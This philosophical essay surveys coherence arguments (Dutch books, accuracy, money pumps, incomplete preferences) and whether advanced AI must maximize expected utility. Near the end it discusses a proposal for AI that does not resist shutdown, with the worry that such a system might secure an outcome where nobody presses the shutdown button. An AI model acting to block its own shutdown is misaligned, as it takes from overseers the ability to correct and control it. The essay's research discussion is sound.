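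Incoherent prices would certainly lose Maya money if she had to post them and a profit-seeking opponent could then choose which side of each bet to take, so in that situation she should post coherent ones. Even so, her beliefs need not match the prices she posts. Suppose she must post a price for a ticket that pays $1 if 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. She has no idea whether it is, and a credence of 0.5 seems reasonable. But the number is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287, so the ticket cannot pay, and if she posts 50 cents, an opponent who knows this can sell it to her for a certain profit. She might do better to guess and post either 0 or $1, since a correct guess would cost her nothing, but that would be an odd reason to become certain. The axioms as philosophers often state them require full confidence in every necessary truth. This is one reason researchers have looked for weaker standards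 for credences in unproved mathematics, such as logical induction.

The argument for additivity also assumes that someone who accepts each bet separately will accept them all together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. She might risk $2 on either of two wagers but not on both, because losing both would mean walking home. Defenders can state the prizes in units of utility instead of dollars, but they must then assume that the utility of the bets together equals the sum of their separate utilities. De Finetti suggested keeping the stakes small, though Ramsey had already noted that people may not bother with trifles.

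### Do the bets reveal a fault in the beliefs?

Many defenders reply that the bets only illustrate a fault in Maya's beliefs, one she would still have if she refused to bet. Her two tickets together are worth exactly $1, because one of them must pay. Yet she would give $1 for a dollar bill and $1.20 for the pair of tickets. Ramsey complained that such a person's choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him".

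In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, David Christensen tried to show that incoherent beliefs are defective in themselves. He argued that incoherent credences sanction each bet in some set as fair when the bets cannot all be fair, whether or not the believer has any interest in betting. He later limited this step to "simple agents", who value only money and value every dollar equally, and reasoned that if incoherent credences are defective in a simple agent, they are defective in anyone. But credences sanction bets only in combination with preferences, so the defect could lie in the combination.

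Brian Hedden has pointed out that the argument also assumes part of what it is supposed to prove, namely that Maya's credences in rain and no rain add up to 1. Buying a ticket on rain for 60 cents would gain her 40 cents if it rains and lose her 60 cents if it doesn't. Weighting each outcome by her credence gives 0.6 × 40 − 0.6 × 60 = −12 cents, so by her own credences the ticket is a bad buy. She would break even at 50 cents, and at that price the two tickets cost exactly $1 and she loses nothing. The fair price is 60 cents only if her credence in no rain is 0.4, so that the two credences add up to 1.

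De Finetti could have answered that a person's credence is the price she considers fair, so if Maya will pay only 50 cents, her credence in rain was 0.5 all along. This reply saves the argument but makes it about prices, so it may not apply to a person who feels 60% sure of rain and 60% sure of no rain. The argument is strongest against a system that uses its credences to set prices.

### Credences without exact numbers

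The standard argument also requires a person to buy and sell at the same price. The statistician Peter Walley dropped this requirement in a theory he published in 1991. Suppose Omar thinks the probability of rain is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6 but can't narrow it down. He will pay up to 40 cents for a ticket on rain, sell one for 60 cents or more, and do nothing at prices in between. He treats tickets on no rain the same way. A bookmaker who sells him both tickets gets at most 80 cents and must pay out $1. A bookmaker who buys both from him pays at least $1.20 and gets $1 back.

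Omar is safe because a person with a credence of exactly 0.5 in rain would consider all his trades favourable, and bets that are all fair or favourable by one coherent set of credences can't add up to a guaranteed loss. Walley showed more generally that a set of buying and selling prices avoids sure loss exactly when at least one coherent assignment of probabilities fits all the prices. Omar doesn't have to choose one, so he can avoid sure loss without having an exact credence in anything.

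Walley used the word "coherent" for a stricter condition than avoiding sure loss. Selling a ticket on no rain for 60 cents has the same results as buying a ticket on rain for 40 cents, since either trade gains 60 cents if it rains and loses 40 cents if it doesn't. If Omar would buy the rain ticket for 40 cents but insisted on 70 cents for the no-rain ticket, he would still be safe from sure loss, but he would have overlooked that his price for the rain ticket implies he should sell the no-rain ticket for 60 cents.

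Someone whose credence is a range can miss a sure gain. If Omar is offered a ticket on rain for 45 cents and then a ticket on no rain for 45 cents, he may turn down both, although together they cost 90 cents and pay $1. Adam Elga has used cases like this to argue that rational credences must be exact. Omar's defenders can reply that if he knows both offers are coming, he can consider them together and accept. If he doesn't know, it is hard to see what he did wrong in refusing the first. Once he has refused it, the sure gain is gone whether or not he buys the second.

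### Cox's theorem

The physicist Richard Cox took a different approach in 1946 and used no bets at all. He assumed that a single number gives the plausibility of each claim in the light of given information. He also assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of A and that of B supposing A. Finally, reasoning in different ways from the same information must give the same answer. For example, one can work out the plausibility of "A and B and C" by combining A with B first, or B with C first. If F is the rule for combining two plausibilities, the two routes agree only if

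F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

Cox showed that if F is smooth enough, it must amount to multiplication on some scale. His theorem is that a change of scale can convert the plausibilities of anyone who reasons this way into probabilities. The original numbers need not obey the axioms of probability. For example, somebody might rate rain at 0.36 and no rain at 0.16, which add up to 0.52, but the square roots of those numbers, 0.6 and 0.4, add up to 1.

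In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern found a counterexample: a finite set of possibilities with plausibilities that meet Cox's conditions but that no change of scale turns into probabilities. Cox's proof needs the equation to hold for all numbers, but with finitely many claims, only finitely many combinations of x, y and z come up, so it need not. Mathematicians can repair the theorem by assuming that plausibilities take values throughout the range, but a person with opinions about a few dozen things has no obvious reason to accept that. Omar would also reject the assumption that a single number is enough. Even the repaired theorem does not identify anything that an incoherent person loses.

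### Accuracy

The philosopher James Joyce argued in 1998 that a person with incoherent credences loses accuracy. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the claim is true, or to 0 if it is false. A common measure is squared error. If it rains, Maya's credence of 0.6 in rain is off by 0.4 and her credence of 0.6 in no rain is off by 0.6, so her total is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it stays dry, the two errors swap and the total is the same. With a credence of 0.5 in each, her total would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case, so she would be more accurate whether or not it rains.

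The reason is geometrical. Maya's credences are a point on a graph, with her credence in rain on the horizontal axis and her credence in no rain on the vertical one. The truth is at (1, 0) if it rains and at (0, 1) if it doesn't, and all the coherent pairs lie on the line between these points. Maya's pair, (0.6, 0.6), is off the line. The nearest point on the line is (0.5, 0.5), and the path to it meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, her squared distance from either end is therefore the squared distance along the line, 0.50, plus her squared distance from the line, 0.02. Moving to (0.5, 0.5) removes the 0.02 whether or not it rains.

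In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved that for every incoherent set of credences over a finite list of claims, some coherent set is more accurate in every possible case. They also proved that if a set is coherent, no other set is at least as accurate in every case.

Their theorem covers every measure of error that is proper and continuous. A measure is proper if a person always expects the lowest penalty from reporting her actual credence. Under squared error, someone with a credence of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 if she reports 0.6 and 0.2425 if she reports 0.65. Under absolute error, she expects 0.48 for reporting 0.6 and 0.47 for reporting 0.65, so she has a reason to exaggerate. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, proved that the result still holds when continuity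 is replaced by a weaker condition.

Whether some coherent credences are sure to be more accurate than Maya's incoherent ones depends on how we measure accuracy. If we use the plain size of the errors, none are. Whatever her credences in rain and no rain, her total error if it rains and her total error if it doesn't add up to 2, so any change that lowers one total raises the other. Joyce therefore needs a reason to require proper measures, and he gave one in 2009. If a measure is not proper, a person with certain coherent credences will expect some other credences to do at least as well, so she could reasonably switch. But any coherent credences could be the only reasonable response to some body of evidence, in which case she should not switch. Hájek has criticized this argument. Richard Pettigrew defended it in 2016 and also derived proper measures from the idea that accuracy is closeness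 to the ideal credence.

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson objected that a person's evidence can rule out the credences that would guarantee her greater accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) illustrates this with a trick coin. Someone knows that the coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and she has credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Under squared error, every pair of credences that is more accurate however the coin lands has a value other than 0.7 for heads, so she would have to ignore her evidence to get the guaranteed improvement. The example is less troubling than it looks, because a 0.7 chance of heads is also evidence that the chance of tails is 0.3, which already counted against her credence of 0.6 in tails.

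The argument for coherence is strongest when a person's beliefs don't affect what they are about. Suppose instead that a mind reader controls whether some claim is true. If your credences are 0.8 in the claim and 0.1 in its denial, he makes it true. If you have any other credences, he makes the claim false when your credence in it is above 0.5 and true otherwise. The incoherent pair has a total squared error of 0.05, and no coherent pair can get below 0.50. The theorem still holds, since some coherent pair would have a lower error than 0.8 and 0.1 if the facts stayed fixed, but here changing your credences can change the facts. Joyce and Pettigrew both accept that the incoherent pair is the rational one in this case.

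The comparison also has to be between people with opinions on the same claims. If Maya had a credence of 0.5 in rain and no opinion on the claim that it won't rain, her total error would be only 0.25. Using the average error instead of the total avoids this result, but then a person would do best to have a single opinion, about something trivially true. Jennifer Carr, who began the study of such comparisons, noted that they raise problems like those moral philosophers face when comparing populations of different sizes.

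### The benefit of being less incoherent

Few people could make all their credences exactly coherent, so it matters whether getting part of the way helps. For Maya, it does:

| Credences in rain and no rain | Total squared error, rain or dry | Sure loss on two $1 tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.52 | 20 cents |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.505 | 10 cents |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | none |

Moving halfway to coherence halves her loss to the bookmaker but removes three-quarters of the avoidable error, because that error grows with the square of her distance from coherence. Small incoherences therefore add very little avoidable error. Becoming coherent guarantees an improvement of 0.00005 for credences of 0.6 and 0.41, compared with 0.32 for credences of 0.9 and 0.9.

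Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel generalized this point in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2022). They show that, for suitable measures of incoherence and inaccuracy, certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. In her book *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel argues that people with incoherent credences can always make a change of this kind that also reduces what a bookmaker could win from them. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, argues that Staffel's strategy needs a small adjustment.

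Some ways of becoming coherent could make Maya less accurate. For example, she could move to 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in no rain. If it then stayed dry, her total error would be 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, about three times what it was when she was incoherent. The theorem guarantees that some coherent credences are more accurate than hers whether or not it rains, but most coherent credences don't meet that standard.

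The two people with opposite views about HIV and AIDS differ far more in accuracy than Maya's options do. The person who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS has a total squared error of 1.96. The incoherent person, who is 99.9% sure that it does and 1% sure that it doesn't, has a total of about 0.0001. She could guarantee an improvement of about 0.00004 by moving to 99.45% and 0.55%. The first person's credences are already coherent, so no change would guarantee him any improvement, and he needs evidence about HIV to become more accurate.

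## Do incoherent preferences carry a guaranteed cost?

In 1955 Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes described an academic, here called Nina, whose preferences among three jobs form a cycle. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells the story. Nina has a contract for a full professorship at $5,000 a year, but the dean could instead make her an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. She prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in rank costs her only $500. But she prefers assistant to full, because $1,000 is too much to give up for prestige.

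Suppose the dean charges a cent for each change of contract. Nina pays one cent to swap the full professorship for the assistant one, another to move up to associate, and a third to become a full professor again. She preferred each new contract to the one she gave up, but she ends up with her original contract and three cents less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

### Pumping someone who looks ahead

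Nina can avoid this if she knows which offers are coming. If she became an associate professor, she would pay to become a full professor. Moving from assistant to associate would therefore leave her a full professor with three cents less, and she would rather stay an assistant professor. So she pays one cent to become an assistant professor and stops there. She prefers that job to the one she started with, so the dean has not exploited her.

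Gustafsson gets around this by changing the offers. The dean now makes up to three, and leaves as soon as Nina accepts one:

1. Pay a cent and keep the full professorship.
2. Swap the full professorship for the associate one, free.
3. Swap the full professorship for the assistant one, free.

If the dean eventually offered the assistant professorship, Nina would take it. Knowing this, she would accept the associate professorship if he offered it, because she prefers associate to assistant. So she pays the cent at the start, because she prefers being a full professor with one cent less to being an associate professor. If she had refused all three offers, she would have kept both the full professorship and the cent. If her preferences stay cyclic no matter how much she has paid, a longer version of the scheme costs her over $1 million.

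Nina could also decide at the start to refuse every offer and stick to that decision, which philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson objects that when the dean offers her the assistant professorship, she would be turning down a job she prefers for the sake of a plan that no longer serves her ends. If adopting the plan changes her preferences, so that she stops wanting the assistant professorship, she has escaped only by giving up her cyclic preferences. The second objection is convincing, but the first assumes that a choice should depend only on what is still available, which defenders of resolute choice deny. They can point out that Nina ends up a cent richer if she keeps to her plan than if she reconsiders at every step.

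Whether someone's preferences are cyclic depends on how we describe the options. Suppose a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because turning down mountaineering to stay at home would be cowardly. If we count staying at home as a coward as a different outcome from just staying at home, his preferences aren't cyclic. Gustafsson allows such distinctions only where it is rational to care about the difference. That restriction is reasonable, but it means we can't use a money pump to show that a preference is irrational until we have some view of what it is rational to care about.

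Nina will probably never meet a dean like this one. Gustafsson considers that irrelevant because he assumes that preferences which force a person to be irrational in one possible situation are irrational in every situation. He says he is not trying to show that avoiding cycles is useful or that cycles are likely to do harm. His argument therefore supports the claim that people ought to avoid cycles much more directly than the claim that cycles will leave them worse off.

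But inconsistent choices can be wasteful even when no one exploits them. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, describes a hospital administrator who has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If he pays for the transplant and turns down ten such machines, he saves one life instead of thirty. To avoid this kind of waste, he has to spend roughly as if a life had the same price throughout his budget.

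### From cycles to transitivity

Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic pump works only against cycles, whereas transitivity rules out other patterns too. Suppose Hugo can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, and is indifferent within each pair. He can tell one lump from three, and prefers three. His preferences don't form a cycle, but they aren't transitive, because transitivity would require him to be indifferent between one lump and three.

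Gustafsson had extended the argument in 2010 by offering someone like Hugo gambles instead of cups. Suppose the roll of a die decides how many lumps he gets:

| Gamble | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Blue | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |
| Green | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |

Hugo is indifferent between the results of red and blue if he rolls 4 or less, and he prefers red's result if he rolls 5 or 6. If he always prefers a gamble that is at least as good in every case and better in some, he must prefer red to blue. By the same reasoning, he prefers blue to green and green to red. His preferences now form a cycle, which an exploiter can use as the dean used Nina's.

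Hugo could reply that each gamble gives him a one-in-three chance of each cup, so he is indifferent between all of them. He would then have to reject the rule that produced the cycle. That is uncomfortable because the rule is plausible, but the argument for transitivity depends on it, or something like it, as an extra assumption.

### What the expected utility theorems assume

Transitive and complete preferences rank a person's options. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern needed two more axioms to represent her as maximizing expected utility. Here, pX + (1 − p)Z means a lottery that gives X with probability p and otherwise gives Z, where 0 < p < 1.

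- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, then she prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, for every Z and every p.
- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then she prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to Y for some p, and prefers Y to qX + (1 − q)Z for some q, also between 0 and 1.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive, independent and continuous if and only if some utility function fits them. A utility function fits her preferences if she finds one lottery at least as desirable as another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility.

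Many people violate independence. In Yudkowsky's version of a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Each gamble in the second pair is a coin toss for the matching option in the first. No utility function can fit both preferences. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m), and the second implies that 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m). Doubling both sides of the second inequality gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first.

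Gustafsson's money pump for independence works as follows. Rosa prefers a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but she prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A coin will be tossed, and a switch is set to "risky". If the coin lands heads, she gets nothing. If it lands tails, she gets a 90% chance of $5 million, unless she then moves the switch to "safe", which is free and gives her $1 million instead. She knows she would move it after tails, so before the toss she in effect has a 50% chance of $1 million. Locking the switch on "risky" would give her a 45% chance of $5 million, which she prefers, so she pays a cent to lock it. She could have had the same gamble for nothing by leaving the switch alone.

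Continuity is harder to defend in this way. Someone might prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but refuse any risk of death, however small, for the second candy bar. If she already faced a tiny risk of death, even one in a trillion, she would pay a fixed sum to remove it. Gustafsson calls his argument "almost" a money pump. It is weaker than the others because she gets something for her money.

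Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived them from preferences between acts, each of which has an outcome in every possible state of the world. His axioms include completeness, transitivity and a version of independence, which says that if two acts have the same outcome in some state, a person's preference between them doesn't depend on what that outcome is. He proved that a person whose preferences satisfy these and some more technical axioms acts as if she has coherent credences and utilities and maximizes expected utility.

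Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, from the 1940s, is the only one of the three that mentions dominated strategies. According to Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, it assumes a set of possible worlds, a utility for every outcome and an agent that makes observations. It concludes that an agent could reach any undominated way of acting on those observations by starting with some credences, updating them by Bayes's rule and maximizing expected utility.

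The woman with the umbrella can illustrate it. She values staying dry with free hands at 10, carrying the umbrella at 7 and getting wet at 0. Suppose she has a barometer that reads low on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. She has four policies to choose from:

| When she takes the umbrella | Average utility if it rains | Average utility if dry | Best if her initial credence in rain is |
|---|---|---|---|
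| Always | 7 | 7 | above about 0.63 |
| When the barometer is low | 5.6 | 9.4 | about 0.10 to 0.63 |
| Never | 0 | 10 | below about 0.10 |
| When the barometer is high | 1.4 | 7.6 | never best |

Taking the umbrella only when the barometer is high is worse, whether or not it rains, than taking it only when the barometer is low, so no credence in rain would justify it. Each of the other policies is best for some credence. But the calculation assumes the agent's utilities from the start, so it can't show that an agent must have them.

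### The missing axiom

Yudkowsky claims that anyone who can't be viewed as maximizing expected utility is following a dominated strategy. He says that his examples are not proofs and that, as far as he understands it, the real argument is Wald's theorem. Many writers on AI safety go further and argue that a sufficiently advanced AI system will not follow dominated strategies, and will therefore behave as an expected utility maximizer.

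The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that no theorem establishes Yudkowsky's claim. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect axioms with utility functions and don't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems concern guaranteed losses, but they and Cox's theorem restrict credences, not preferences. Wald's theorem connects dominated strategies with expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences are complete and transitive. An agent with a preferential gap can't be represented as maximizing expected utility, but none of these theorems shows that it must follow a dominated strategy.

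Critics replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Arbital uses the term for any theorem showing that an agent must be consistent in some way or suffer some penalty, and such theorems exist. For example, suppose an agent has a price, which may be negative, for every switch from one situation to another. If nobody can make money by taking the agent on a round trip, and it would pay to go from X to Y and from Y to Z, then it must demand money to go from Z back to X.

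This is a real theorem, but it rules out only cycles, and it assumes the agent has a price for every switch. The critics were right that the phrase has a broader use, but Thornley's substantive point still holds because that use doesn't provide the missing argument for completeness.

### A painting and a violin

Suppose Iris owns a painting, A, and has a preferential gap between it and a violin, B. She prefers A to A-minus, which is the painting and a dollar less, but a dollar isn't enough to settle her comparison with the violin, so she has no preference between B and either A or A-minus.

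A dealer offers her the violin (B) for her painting (A), and then offers the painting back for the violin and a dollar, which would leave her with A-minus. Neither trade goes against her preferences, so she might accept both and end up with her painting and a dollar less. But unlike Nina, she never has to accept. If she stops after the first trade, she has a violin that she doesn't consider worse than the painting, so the dealer has no guaranteed profit.

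Thornley suggests that Iris could protect herself by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. She turned down the painting when she took the violin, so under this rule she must now refuse the painting with a dollar less. Refusing it doesn't go against her preferences, because she has no preference between that option and the violin.

The rule never requires a person to choose an option she likes less if she knows what offers are coming, looks ahead and has transitive preferences. Suppose she has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. She prefers Y to Z, but the rule forbids Y because it is worse than X. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. She would then have turned down X knowing that both Y and Z were worse, which someone who looks ahead would not do.

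Gustafsson thinks that completeness is nevertheless a requirement of rationality. He agrees that the two trades don't make a convincing pump, but holds that Iris's first trade was already irrational, because it could lead to a loss and could not lead to anything she prefers to the painting. He then uses this principle of caution to construct a pump that leaves her no choice. The dealer makes up to four offers and leaves as soon as she accepts one:

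1. Pay $1 and keep the painting.
2. Pay $2 and keep the painting.
3. Swap the painting for the violin, free.
4. Swap the painting for the violin and pay $1.

If the dealer reached the last offer, Iris might accept or refuse it. She should therefore take the violin when he offers it free, because refusing can't get her anything she prefers to the violin and might leave her with the violin and a dollar less. When he offers to let her keep the painting for $2, she might accept, or she might refuse and get the violin. She should therefore pay $1 at the start, because refusing might cost her $2 and can't get her anything she prefers to keeping the painting and losing $1. She ends up paying $1 for a painting she could have kept for nothing.

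Thornley's rule blocks this money pump too. If Iris had refused the free violin, she would not pay $1 for it, and if she had refused to pay $1 for the painting, she would not pay $2. So if she refuses the first offer, she will end up with the painting or the violin at no cost, and she has no reason to pay.

Gustafsson replies that the offers Iris has already refused are sunk costs and should not affect what she does next. But worrying about sunk costs is usually a mistake because it makes people pass up something they now prefer. Nina would have to do that to stick to her plan, but Iris would not. Her preferences don't determine which option to take, so she loses nothing by choosing based on her history. Gustafsson's principle of caution also forbids her to swap the painting for the violin even if she is certain that she will stop there. He acknowledges that this may seem puzzling, and it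 seems a lot to accept in order to keep the axiom.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a formal version of the defence. Under Petersen's choice rule, an agent may choose any plan acceptable now that was not worse, at an earlier stage, than another plan acceptable now. The agent's preferences can be incomplete and even intransitive, as long as they contain no cycle in which each option is at least as desirable as the next and one is strictly preferred. Petersen proves that when such an agent knows what choices lie ahead, it never ends up with something it likes less than another option it could have had. A further theorem extends the result to chance events for agents that reason backwards from the end.

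### Would such an agent complete its preferences anyway?

An agent can have preferential gaps because it resembles a committee. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* shows that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms for expected utility means that the agent's preferences are represented by a set of expected utilities instead of a single one. The agent prefers one option to another only if every expected utility in the set assigns the first option a higher value.

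In "Why Subagents?" (2019), John Wentworth described an agent that won't trade an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for an anchovy one. No utility function over toppings describes it, but he saw no reason to think that anyone could exploit it. Four years later, he and David Lorell retracted this in "Why Not Subagents?" and argued that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies. They worry that the subagents that make up such an agent could all gain from a bargain made in advance.

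Suppose two trustees run a museum and trade only if neither objects. One cares only about paintings and the other only about instruments. Tomorrow a dealer will offer either an important painting for a minor violin or an important violin for a minor painting, with equal probability. Each trustee values gaining an important piece at 3 and losing a minor one at −1. If they wait for the offer, one of them will object and the museum will refuse it, so each gains 0. If they agree today to accept whichever offer comes, each has an expected gain of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.

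Refusing both offers is therefore worse by the museum's own preferences, though it doesn't guarantee a loss as the dean's offers do. Petersen's agent would avoid this mistake because it compares whole plans before it starts. But the museum can also accept only the painting or only the violin, which gives one trustee an expected gain of 1.5 and the other an expected loss of 0.5. Neither plan is worse for both trustees than the bargain.

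A single person could give the painting lover's values a weight of w and the other trustee's a weight of 1 − w. She would accept either offer if w is between 1/4 and 3/4, only the painting if w is higher, and only the violin if w is lower. She would never refuse both. Any sensible plan the museum follows will look like the plan of someone with complete preferences, but the museum's preferences don't determine which plan it follows.

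Wentworth and Petersen disagree about whether this amounts to completing one's preferences. In a discussion of Petersen's result, Wentworth argued that what matters is how the agent behaves, and that once it has chosen a plan, it acts as if its preferences were complete. On this view, Petersen's rule just moves the completion to the start. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. When the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it preferred hay, and it might choose the water next time. Wentworth's description works well for predicting the rest of one plan, but poorly for predicting what the agent would do if it could start again.

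New options can narrow the agent's choices further. Suppose Iris swaps her painting for the violin, and the dealer unexpectedly offers her the painting back for a dollar. Petersen's rule forbids her to accept, so here she acts as if she preferred the violin. But Petersen proves that this narrowing has limits. Suppose Iris can rank all paintings against one another and all violins against one another, but no painting against any violin. If she is offered a painting and a violin, and neither is worse than anything else she could have had, including what she has already turned down, the rule lets her take either.

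Petersen is interested in the question because of Thornley's proposal for AI systems that don't resist being shut down. Such a system would have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, so it would have no reason to use resources to influence when it is shut down. Wentworth worries that it would choose one outcome at the start, such as nobody pressing the shutdown button, and then work to secure it. Petersen replies that Thornley's proposal places further conditions on how the system acts, but had not yet worked out how those conditions combine with the choice rule.

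### Which axioms do the arguments secure?

Gustafsson's full pumps share several assumptions. The agent looks ahead, never knowingly pays for what it could keep free, and judges each choice only by what is still available. Preferences that fail in one possible situation are irrational in all. Apart from the pump for completeness, they also assume that an agent will pay at least some small amount for what it prefers. The axioms differ in what else they need:

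| Axiom | What else the argument needs |
|---|---|
| No cycles of strict preference | Nothing |
| Independence, weak form: no outright reversals like Rosa's | Nothing |
| Completeness | The principle of caution, and gaps that small losses on either side leave open |
| Transitivity | Completeness, and a rule such as the one that gave Hugo a cycle |
| Independence, full form | Completeness, transitivity and a rule about improving the prizes in a lottery |
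| Continuity | Completeness, transitivity, full independence and a ban on something close to exploitation |

The first two rows are the best supported, and neither depends on completeness, but they aren't enough to give an agent a utility function. Every other row depends on completeness, and the money-pump argument for completeness fails if Iris is allowed to consider what she has already refused.

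An advanced AI system could therefore be very hard to exploit without maximizing expected utility. Adam Bales, in a 2023 article in *Philosophical Studies*, also rejects the argument that a system that avoids exploitation will maximize expected utility. Yudkowsky's claim is more plausible as a description of how an agent looks while carrying out a single well-made plan, as in the museum example.

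An agent with gaps needs either memory or a plan. If Iris forgot what she had turned down, the dealer could take a dollar from her repeatedly. She could protect herself by refusing every trade unless she prefers what she is offered, as Wentworth's pizza eater does. But then she would refuse to swap the painting for the violin even when the dealer was about to offer her the painting plus a dollar for the violin.

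## Does coherence rule out any behaviour, and does anything push systems towards it?

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects to the usual use of the theorems, pointing out that any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. So even if every capable system had to maximize expected utility, we would not know how any of them would behave.

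His construction starts from a system's policy, which gives an action a for every history h, where a history is everything that has happened so far. The utility function is then:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy gives action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

A robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function that gives one point for each step on which it twitches. Over 100 steps it scores 100, and it would have scored 99 if it had done something else on one of them. An agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A" also maximizes a utility function of this kind, as does one that follows a long list of random actions. Nobody can exploit the twitching robot either, because it would never make a trade.

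The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't exclude such cases, because most of its axioms concern lotteries. If every action has a certain result, the axioms require little more than a transitive ranking of outcomes. And if an outcome is the whole history of the world, only one outcome ever occurs, so an observer can always rank it first.

Shah disputes the inference that a very intelligent AI system must have goals because it must be coherent. He agrees that nobody would build an intelligent robot that only twitches, but that reflects what people choose to build, and no theorem implies it. He also expects that a system with an explicit utility function written into it would usually pursue goals, because the function would have to be fairly simple. The money pumps of the previous section still apply to agents that want something, but his objection means they cannot show that an agent wants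 anything.

### What counts as the same outcome?

Suppose a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. Yudkowsky treats circular trips like this as a standard case of incoherence. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, gives two definitions of coherent behaviour that lead to different verdicts:

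- Coherence over states: each momentary state of the world has a fixed value, and the agent always chooses the action with the best expected total from then on. The past matters only for what it reveals about the present and future.
- Coherence over trajectories: the agent assigns values to complete courses of the world, from beginning to end.

No set of choices is incoherent under the second definition. The traveller, for example, may simply like round trips. Her choices seem incoherent under the first, because she paid $150 to end up where she started when she could have stayed there for nothing. But she is now a little older and remembers the journey. If those differences are enough to make it a new state, the first definition excludes nothing either.

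Broome, like Gustafsson, would treat two outcomes as different only where it is rational to care about the difference. A tourist can reasonably care about having seen San Jose and Berkeley, so her trip is not a cycle. Someone looking for a place to live, who pays for each leg because she prefers the next city to the last, can't deny that hers is a cycle by mentioning the sunburn. The two women make the same payments, and we can tell them apart only by judging what is worth caring about. We easily make such judgments about one another, but as Ngo notes, no coherence theorem prevents an agent from attaching enormous importance to a difference that we would ignore, such as the exact pattern of static on a television.

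Ngo also argues that coherence over states excludes goals that seem sensible. An author might want at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand. The world never contains enough information at any single moment to settle whether she has succeeded, because the records may be lost or false. A pianist may want to play a whole piece, and would not be satisfied by playing the last note with a false memory of the rest. Iris, who protected herself by never accepting anything worse than what she had turned down, also bases her choices partly on her past.

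He concluded that researchers should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and instead speak of goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgment. He later added that he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad argument. The difficulty doesn't depend on their exact wording, because any behaviour counts as coherent if outcomes are described in enough detail, and even reasonable people count as incoherent if outcomes are described too coarsely.

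One way to give the idea some content is to ask whether it is useful to describe a system as a utility maximizer. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, if it makes sense to model a system that way, its behaviour will look goal-directed, at least to whoever is modelling it. The twitching robot fails this test. Its utility function is just a list of its twitches, so nobody could write the function down without already knowing what the robot would do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns Dennett's test of predictive usefulness into a formal measure of how goal-directed a system is. This seems a sound way to tell a chess program from a twitching robot, but it relies mainly on prediction and little on the axioms of utility theory.

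### Checking for coherence without knowing the goal

John Wentworth replies that coherence does exclude some behaviour once we decide which outcomes a system is supposed to care about. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (Wentworth, 2024) begins with a program that stores the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), in which each number from the third onwards is the sum of the two before it. Suppose an error changes the sixth entry from 8 to 11. Anyone who sees only the fourth, fifth and sixth entries can tell that something is wrong, because 3 + 5 is not 11. Wentworth calls a store of numbers coherent if every small part of it passes a local check like this.

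Passing the check doesn't guarantee the right answers. The list 2, 2, 4, 6, 10 also passes, but its numbers are wrong because it starts from the wrong ones. Passing every local check makes the whole list correct only if the first two entries are correct.

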